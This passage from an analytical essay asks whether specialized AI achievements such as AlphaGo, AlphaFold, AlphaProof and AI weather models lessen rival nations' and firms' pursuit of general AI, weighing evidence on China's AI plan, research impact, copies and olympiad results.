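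The government's next decisions also don't fit a simple Sputnik story. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, it named fifteen scientific "megaprojects" to run until 2030, including quantum communication and neuroscience but not AI. It added AI in February 2017, acting on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering for "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) bases that idea on China's social needs and the changing information environment. Officials may have settled most of the original list before the match, but they could have reopened it sooner if they had been in a hurry.

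In October 2016, the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI. Baidu searches for the subject jumped again, and Ding mentions analysts who found similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan. The World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016) describes an American document from that autumn which showed that Chinese researchers had been publishing more journal articles on deep learning than Americans since mid-2013, with about 350 to 260 in 2015. Deep learning uses large neural networks, as AlphaGo did. The document concluded that the United States would have to invest more. Chinese officials could use it as a model for their own plan, but could also see it as a sign that Washington intended to compete.

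The opening section of the Chinese plan, on the strategic situation, fits this explanation. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and refers to the strategies of other developed countries, but doesn't mention AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence, though, because an official document would be unlikely to dwell on a foreign company's victory over the national champion.

China also had domestic reasons for turning to AI. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) point to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to gain a new office for AI. They also stress problems that the government wanted AI to relieve, such as the cost of healthcare in an aging country. Creemers compares the plan to a long wish list, unlike the American moon program, which had one clear objective.

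AlphaGo probably helped people who already wanted a national AI strategy get one sooner or on a larger scale. China would probably have adopted such a strategy even if AlphaGo had lost.

### What rivals learned from a Go program

Chinese companies copied the specialized system. Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, built a Go program called Fine Art, which won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. But having a Go program evidently didn't satisfy the companies' interest in AI, since they were also investing in much broader research. Quartz reported that Baidu received state support for a national deep learning laboratory in February 2017, and that Tencent opened an AI laboratory in Seattle in May.

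AlphaGo itself added almost nothing to N, the decision model's term for the value of specialized systems alone, because no economy needs a Go program. To a government, the match mattered as evidence of what other AI systems would soon do. Dominic Barton (2017), then the head of the consultancy McKinsey, made that inference explicit in *中国人工智能的未来之路* ("The Future Path of AI in China"), a paper for a forum of Chinese officials and foreign executives. He wrote that AlphaGo had proved machines could think like people, or even better, and recommended AI as a new source of growth for a country whose supply of young workers was shrinking.

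Barton's claim about thinking goes much too far, but a more modest version was reasonable. Silver and colleagues had explained that AlphaGo's networks resembled those already used to classify images and recognize faces. Kai-Fu Lee contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using custom hardware and rules of thumb supplied by chess masters. Deep Blue's methods were of little use elsewhere, whereas progress in deep learning would carry over to many other tasks. A well-informed official had good reason to raise their estimates of both N and T (the value of AI with general systems included). The plan's language about competition suggests that P, the value of being ahead or not falling behind, was high too.

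DeepMind's next result strengthened the case for a higher T. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play and learned without human games. DeepMind used the same algorithm to train separate systems for Go, chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. The chess system overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and then played 100 games against it without a loss. Generating the practice games alone took 5,000 of Google's specialized chips.

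Each of the three systems remained specialized. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. DeepMind nevertheless emphasized the breadth of the method, describing it in the AlphaZero paper as "general-purpose" and able to reach superhuman performance in "many challenging domains". In its 2025 paper on AGI safety, DeepMind still placed the Go programs in a trend toward more general systems. A campaigner presenting AlphaZero as a reason to stop at specialized systems would have had to contradict its developers. AlphaZero appeared five months after the Chinese plan, so it can't have influenced the plan's goals.

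The case supports the worry that a specialized success can backfire. When nobody presents the success as an argument for restraint, a rival may reasonably conclude that all AI is more valuable than it had thought and that it has to catch up.

The AlphaGo episode is much weaker evidence about demonstrations that come with an argument for forgoing general AI. Nobody asked China in 2016 to forgo general AI or offered a limit that would also bind American companies, so Chinese officials never had to consider whether specialized systems would be enough. The demonstration was also a contest that a Chinese champion lost in public, and it produced nothing a ministry could use. A new medicine or a better flood warning would give a government something to keep if it gave up general AI, without requiring a public defeat.

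A message of restraint would still have had limited effect. It would have sounded insincere coming from DeepMind, and it would not have changed the technical evidence, whoever delivered it. The military planners who studied the match in April 2016 worked out its relevance to command for themselves, and they could have done so even if DeepMind had urged everyone to stop at Go.

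## AlphaFold and how rivals responded to it

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and within a year biologists in almost any country could use its results for free. Unlike AlphaGo, it gave rivals something they could use, so it is a fairer test of whether success with a specialized system makes rivals want general AI less.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to know its shape.

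Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA. Finding the protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). As a result, biologists know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have experimental structures for fewer than 0.1% of them.

A computer cannot find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes per second, a full search would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

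AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution to narrow down a protein's possible shapes. It finds related proteins from other organisms and aligns their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes too. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close to each other in the folded shape.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the next step, in which a neural network called the Evoformer works on two tables. One table holds the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, which gradually accumulates information about their relative position. The network uses attention, a technique also found in language models, to calculate how much each entry should influence the others. If amino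 acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the Evoformer updates each pair's entry using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with a third amino acid.

Next, a structure module converts these tables into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so biologists can see which parts of a prediction to trust.

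### The contest, the database and AlphaFold 3

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has compared methods like this one. The organizers hand out the sequences of proteins whose experimental structures nobody has published yet, so the teams cannot look up the answers. The main score is

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4,

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their experimental position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would score 89.

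Until 2016, winning teams at CASP rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, a level the assessors had long considered equal to an experimental result. It scored 244.0 points in the overall ranking and the next team scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. CASP's founder, John Moult, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved.

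The qualification matters because AlphaFold 2 fails on proteins that have no fixed shape. It also typically predicts a protein's default state, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when another molecule is attached. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental results, which estimated that about 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were in the wrong place.

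DeepMind first planned to let scientists submit one sequence at a time. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told Cleo Abram in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* that he worked out during a meeting that the company could predict the structure of every known protein within a year. At ten seconds each, 200 million proteins would take one machine about 63 years, but DeepMind had many machines. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later, the free database had more than 200 million.

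AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Hassabis had spun out of Google, and published it without the code. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, given the system's commercial value. DeepMind released the code six months later, but only for noncommercial use.

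In October 2024, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins.

### What it changed in research and medicine

The most detailed independent study is by the economists Hill and Stein, who examined what scientists did after July 2021. They expected that free predictions might replace expensive experiments, but researchers kept depositing new experimental structures at about the same rate. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the study period used data that scientists had collected after AlphaFold's release, so the deposits did not come only from earlier projects.

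The predictions made some of those experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers work backward from a pattern of scattered X-rays to the structure that produced it. This is much simpler if they can start from a similar structure. Among proteins with no similar experimental structure, use of this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold 2. By the end of the period, among researchers who used the shortcut on proteins without a close relative and named their starting structure, more than half had taken that structure from AlphaFold.

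To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared studies of about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Some proteins already had an experimental structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little information about them. For the rest, it supplied a structure for the first time. Hill and Stein compared growth rates because scientists had published at least nine times as many papers per protein on those that already had structures. After AlphaFold, basic research on the other proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on that group, with larger increases toward the end of the period. This result shows a shift in what biologists study but doesn't establish how much more they discovered in total.

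In the same comparison, Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins. They measured this research using published tests of whether small molecules attach to a protein, one of the first steps toward a drug. They warn that the estimate is noisy and that companies leave much of this work unpublished. Three years is also a short time, since bringing a drug to market usually takes ten or more.

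*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), a preprint with a different design, supports the finding about research direction. It tracked 245,396 experimental structures. The share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend predicted. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins with high confidence scores, which makes a coincidence less likely.

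DeepMind's own account is more positive. Google DeepMind (2025) claimed that more than 200,000 papers had used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, and that its users submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. The second figure comes from a DeepMind-funded study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a British research group, though the lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

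That study, *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), did find that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more structures. But it couldn't rule out that productive researchers were quicker to adopt AlphaFold 2. That would help explain why AlphaFold's users submitted so many more structures while the total hardly changed. DeepMind also repeated the study's finding that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but left out that the study found no such increase for the researchers themselves.

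The claims about medicine have less evidence behind them. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) in February that computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". At the time, Isomorphic was still doing preclinical tests of its cancer drugs and hoped to start trials in people by the end of the year. The company raised $2.1 billion from investors in 2026, according to Fortune.

In the decision model, AlphaFold raised N, the value of specialized systems alone, but so far mostly for biologists. A health ministry deciding now whether it could do without general AI would have to count the expected benefits of medicines that don't exist yet. Aguirre's and Tegmark's lists of what tools can deliver also rely on expected benefits.

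### Copies in China and elsewhere

Rivals adopted AlphaFold quickly. Some used the free database, and others built their own versions. In China, Baidu produced HelixFold and the start-up DP Technology produced Uni-Fold, both modeled on AlphaFold 2. After AlphaFold 3 came out, Baidu produced HelixFold3, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, produced Protenix.

American groups did the same. OpenFold, which began at Columbia University, supplied the training code that DeepMind had not released with AlphaFold 2. In response to AlphaFold 3, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz, and the start-up Chai Discovery built Chai-1.

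These teams had practical reasons to copy AlphaFold even though it was partly free. DeepMind's licenses at first barred commercial use of AlphaFold 2's trained network, and they still do for AlphaFold 3. A team with its own version can also retrain it on private data and doesn't depend on Google's goodwill. El-Mhamdi and colleagues were writing about general systems, but their point about autonomy seems to apply to specialized ones too.

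The original AlphaFold models remain relevant despite the copies. *Benchmarking open-source tools* reports that AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structures better than Boltz, and that the second version of Boltz was trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. However, easier software did help AlphaFold spread beyond specialists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) measured whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more with computer scientists. The estimated effect declined from 2022 to 2024, which the study attributes to simpler tools such as OpenFold reducing biologists' need for help.

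AlphaFold was also cheap for a large technology company to copy. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's chips, a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a leading language model. Baidu and ByteDance have kept developing general language models alongside their protein predictors. They never had to choose between the two, so their behavior doesn't show which they would have given up.

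AlphaFold 3 also shows a difficulty with offering rivals specialized systems in return for restraint. A rival's N rises only if the rival can use the system. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away when it was mainly a research tool, and became more protective once the technology was worth money to its sister company. Owners have the most reason to withhold the most valuable specialized systems, which are the ones a persuader would want to share.

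### Praise for AlphaFold from companies building general AI

Companies that build general AI praise AlphaFold, but they don't treat it as a substitute for general AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with two large American research institutes, which would use AI agents in their laboratories. Jonah Cool of Anthropic called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" in an interview with Fortune (2026), but said his company was offering something different. Its agents would work with scientists throughout the research process, from analysis to coordinating experiments. Cool had a product to promote, but his argument is a serious challenge to the strategy, because once a specialized system has removed one bottleneck, customers may want general AI for the work that remains.

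Hassabis has used AlphaFold to argue in both directions. Fortune reports that he called it the proof of concept for a coming age of AI-driven abundance. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) cites AlphaFold as a sign that neural networks can learn many more of nature's patterns. Anyone who accepts this view will raise their estimate of T, the value of AI including general systems.

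But he has also said that he would have preferred to build more specialized systems first. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read him this remark, he confirmed it and said he had imagined that the best scientists would have collaborated on AGI the way physicists do at CERN, even if that took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, "narrow AIs" would have supplied cures, new materials and new sources of energy.

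This is close to Aguirre's proposal, and it comes from the head of a leading AGI developer. Few people need less persuading than Hassabis that specialized systems are valuable. He still went on to run Google's general Gemini models because, he said, ChatGPT's success had started a "ferocious" commercial race, and the United States and China were also competing. These pressures are part of P, the positional value of general AI. His example suggests that a company can accept the case for specialized systems and still keep building general AI as long as its competitors do.

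His remarks support delaying AGI more than renouncing it. Even in his ideal world, AGI remained the goal, and the specialized systems would have used general methods that his company was developing in pursuit of it. He also sees advantages in how things turned out, including faster progress and public access to AI only a few months behind what the laboratories have. In the same Guardian interview, he predicted that AI would change the world ten times as much as industrialization did (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*).

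### Why proteins were an unusually good subject

AlphaFold had advantages that few scientific problems offer. The greatest was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists have been filling since the early 1970s. Journals have required researchers to deposit their structures there since the 1990s. Reproducing the archive's roughly 130,000 unique protein structures would cost $13 billion, at $100,000 each. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work.

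The problem also had a clear measure of success, because a computer can quickly score a prediction by how close its amino acids are to their experimental positions. CASP made the result credible because the organizers had no stake in DeepMind's reputation and the answers were secret. Rivals who might have dismissed a company's announcement had much less reason to doubt a contest that their own scientists had been entering for years.

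Ampudia Vicente and Richardson generalize these conditions. They expect predictive AI to do best where a problem has a defined objective, a vast number of possible answers, and ample data or a way to simulate it. Board games meet all three conditions, and a program can generate its own data by playing. Weather forecasting comes close.

Drug development as a whole is harder for AI than predicting protein shapes. Knowing a protein's shape helps with only one step. Chemists still have to find a molecule that attaches to that protein and not to others, then test whether it is safe and helps patients. There is also less data. Of the 570,000 or so proteins in the curated collection that Hill and Stein used, only 1% had any published test of a small molecule between 2017 and 2024. Measuring a drug's effect on patients takes years of trials, which about 90% of candidates fail, and a computer can't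 replace those trials with a quick score.

Genetics falls in between. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to be harmful. Hassabis told Abram that it was the best system of its kind but probably not yet accurate enough to guide treatment. He added that diseases caused by several mutations were harder still.

A government could create some of these conditions on purpose. In 2025 the British government backed OpenBind, a project to collect experimental data on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, for training AI. More archives and blind contests would raise N and be useful whatever happened to general AI. But the Protein Data Bank took half a century to fill, and a rival that expects general AI within a few years may not want to wait for the next archive. A rival that knows how unusual AlphaFold's circumstances were also has good reason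 not to expect the same success in every science.

### General models in biology by 2026

By 2026, general models had begun to do biological research themselves, often by operating specialized software. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Science, an application that connects its general model, Claude, to the programs researchers already use (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

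Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, describes a test in which two versions of Claude used existing protein-design tools to create binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. People gave them a detailed prompt and little further help. Across 15 targets, an average of over 20% of the designs attached, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible than a purely internal one.

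eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude reached 40% on one target, while human entrants in a competition reached 3.7%. That comparison is looser because the humans competed earlier and may not have had the same tools.

Results like these complicate the case for specialized systems. Much of the result came from the design tools, which an expert could have used without Claude. But if a general model makes the same tools more productive, every new specialized system also adds to what a general one can do, and E, the extra value of generality, need not fall.

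A more ambitious claim soon became controversial. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, and named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

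Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested the system could be a new mechanism for gene editing, and shares in several gene-editing companies fell. Outside scientists were more cautious. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own press release. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer-reviewed.

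Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and had shared key results with it. Mestre told the New York Times, in an article The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he feared Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence shows Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledged that other researchers had already identified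 the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the pattern beside it.

If Anthropic's account is right, Claude took less than a day to find a pattern that specialists had found first and thought worth years of study. That would be impressive, and AlphaFold cannot do that kind of open-ended search. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the episode is much weaker evidence of what general models can discover. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because they don't know exactly what Claude had seen. This doubt didn't arise for AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, because the organizers had kept the answers secret.

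## Mathematics and weather forecasting: how long specialized systems keep their lead

A specialized system is a good argument against general AI only while no general model does the same job equally well. In competition mathematics, general models matched DeepMind's specialized systems after about a year. In weather forecasting, specialized systems began to beat the best conventional forecasts in 2023, and weather services on three continents have since adopted them.

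### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians check them by reading. Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user enters short commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved, and a small core program verifies the finished proof. If the program accepts the proof, every step follows, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

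Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind turned this process into something like a board game. AlphaProof's neural network reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's then tries the promising tactics in Lean. Each tactic costs one point, so the value of a position is

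V = −(number of tactics still needed).

If a tactic splits the goal into several parts that all need proofs, V depends only on the part with the longest proof. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, V is −5 rather than −8. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A Go program can practice indefinitely from the same empty board, but a prover needs many different problems, and people had written few of them in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Even an inaccurate translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This practice took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's chips for 20 days.

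For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It practiced on variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, to work out how to prove the original. It solved 33.2% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry with two minutes of search on one chip, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this practice per problem. Even then, it solved only 20.3% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

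AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry by combining a symbolic engine with a language model built on Gemini's architecture, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. The engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can from a diagram. If those facts don't complete the proof, the language model suggests a new point or line, and the engine tries again. The system solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor. About 12% of the problems involve things such as inequalities or three-dimensional shapes, which the system's formal language cannot express.

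### From silver to perfect scores at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of 4.5 hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that its two systems together scored 28 out of 42 that year, one point below gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, but took two to three days on each. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

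The systems also relied on experts to translate the problems into formal language by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of guesses and AlphaProof eliminated the wrong ones. AlphaProof depended on a general model both in training and at the contest, so even when it was the best system available, it was awkward evidence for doing without general AI.

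A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini instead. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked from the official text, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model solved the same five, according to Willison's (2025) post on the Gemini result. Gemini had been given extra training in theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints on Olympiad problems, so it wasn't quite the model the public used. But it didn't need human translators or days of computation, as the previous year's system had.

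In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Xiaohongshu, which runs a social media app known in English as RedNote, entered dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026).

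| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Former IMO medalists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organizers |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 | AI agents |

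The last row comes from Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who tested four more systems himself. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, so these scores deserve less trust than the official ones. Axiom Math, which develops a specialized prover, is on the list alongside the makers of general models. By then the Olympiad was too easy to distinguish specialized systems from general ones.

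### Research mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a harder set of problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, scored about 98% in September on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the score is less independent than a result at the Olympiad.

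General models have also tackled unsolved problems. In August, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra on questions that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), the results came with complete proofs in Lean. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000, based on its prices for an earlier model.

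The largest claims are the least certain. In September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, which the model had produced after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

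Outside mathematicians had not confirmed these results when OpenAI published them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that many of the results have Lean proofs but others don't, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. The ten August results are firmer evidence of what general models can do in research because a computer has checked every step.

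### Specialized provers that still compete

Specialized provers have kept improving too. In December 2025, AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, and proved its answers in Lean. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that AxiomProver finished eight of them within the exam time. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two close competitors: ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 problems, and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved 12. However, Numina-Lean-Agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's general model, so its success is partly due to a general system.

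Geometry offers a better case for specialization. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that HAGeo, a solver that places extra points by rules of thumb, solved 28 of 30 past Olympiad problems and needed less than 20 seconds for each of the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems. Placing those points at random solved 25 of the 30, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. These results suggest that a specialized program can still solve problems in its field quickly and with little computation.

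Specialized provers have also produced work that experts have reviewed. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) quotes Axiom's Ken Ono, who welcomed a result by OpenAI's general model as an "exciting development" and called his own company's work "complementary, but different". Axiom pairs human-readable papers with proofs that Lean can check. Another specialized system, Gauss, wrote roughly 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs for 8 and 24 dimensions that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. For 8 dimensions, it started from a detailed plan that people had prepared.

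General models also rely on Lean to establish that their longest arguments are correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a challenge that set research-level problems, OpenAI wrote that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". But Lean is ordinary software, not a specialized AI system, and it helps both general and specialized provers. In August, Astra, a general model, wrote its own Lean proofs, a task that would have been natural for a specialized prover. It still needed Lean to check the proofs, but it no longer needed a separate AI system to write them.

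### How AI forecasts the weather

Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move between its cells. A supercomputer solves the equations for a few minutes of weather at a time, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

AI weather models instead learn how the weather changes from past data. They are trained mainly on ERA5, an archive from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organization that many European states run together. ERA5 combines historical observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the weather everywhere on Earth, hour by hour. During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state several hours later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error.

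GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, uses the current state and the one six hours earlier:

X(t + 6 h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6 h)).

The model forecasts ten days ahead in 40 six-hour steps, using its own predictions as input for the next step. Each step produces roughly 236 million numbers: 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different altitudes, for each of about 1.04 million points around the globe.

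Huawei's Pangu-Weather was among the first such systems to beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. Bi, Xie and colleagues trained it on 39 years of ERA5 weather data and reported the results in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023). They compared forecasts by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. One standard test is predicting the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's error was about 30 meters, compared with 34 for ECMWF. Its average error in predicting the positions of tropical cyclones five days ahead was 196 kilometers, compared with 272 for ECMWF.

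In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared GraphCast with the same ECMWF forecast on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

Forecasters also want to know how likely different outcomes are, so they run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into one plausible state of the weather. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score,

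CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the actual outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the ensemble. Lower is better. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, an ensemble split evenly between 18 and 22 scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a confident forecast of 22 scores 2. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, found that GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 such comparisons.

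AI models do worse on record-breaking weather than these averages suggest. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model still did better than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on record heat, cold and wind. A network trained on past weather has few or no examples of such events to learn from. AI models also generally depend on physics-based systems for their training data and the starting state of each forecast, so they have not made those systems unnecessary.

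### Who adopted the weather models

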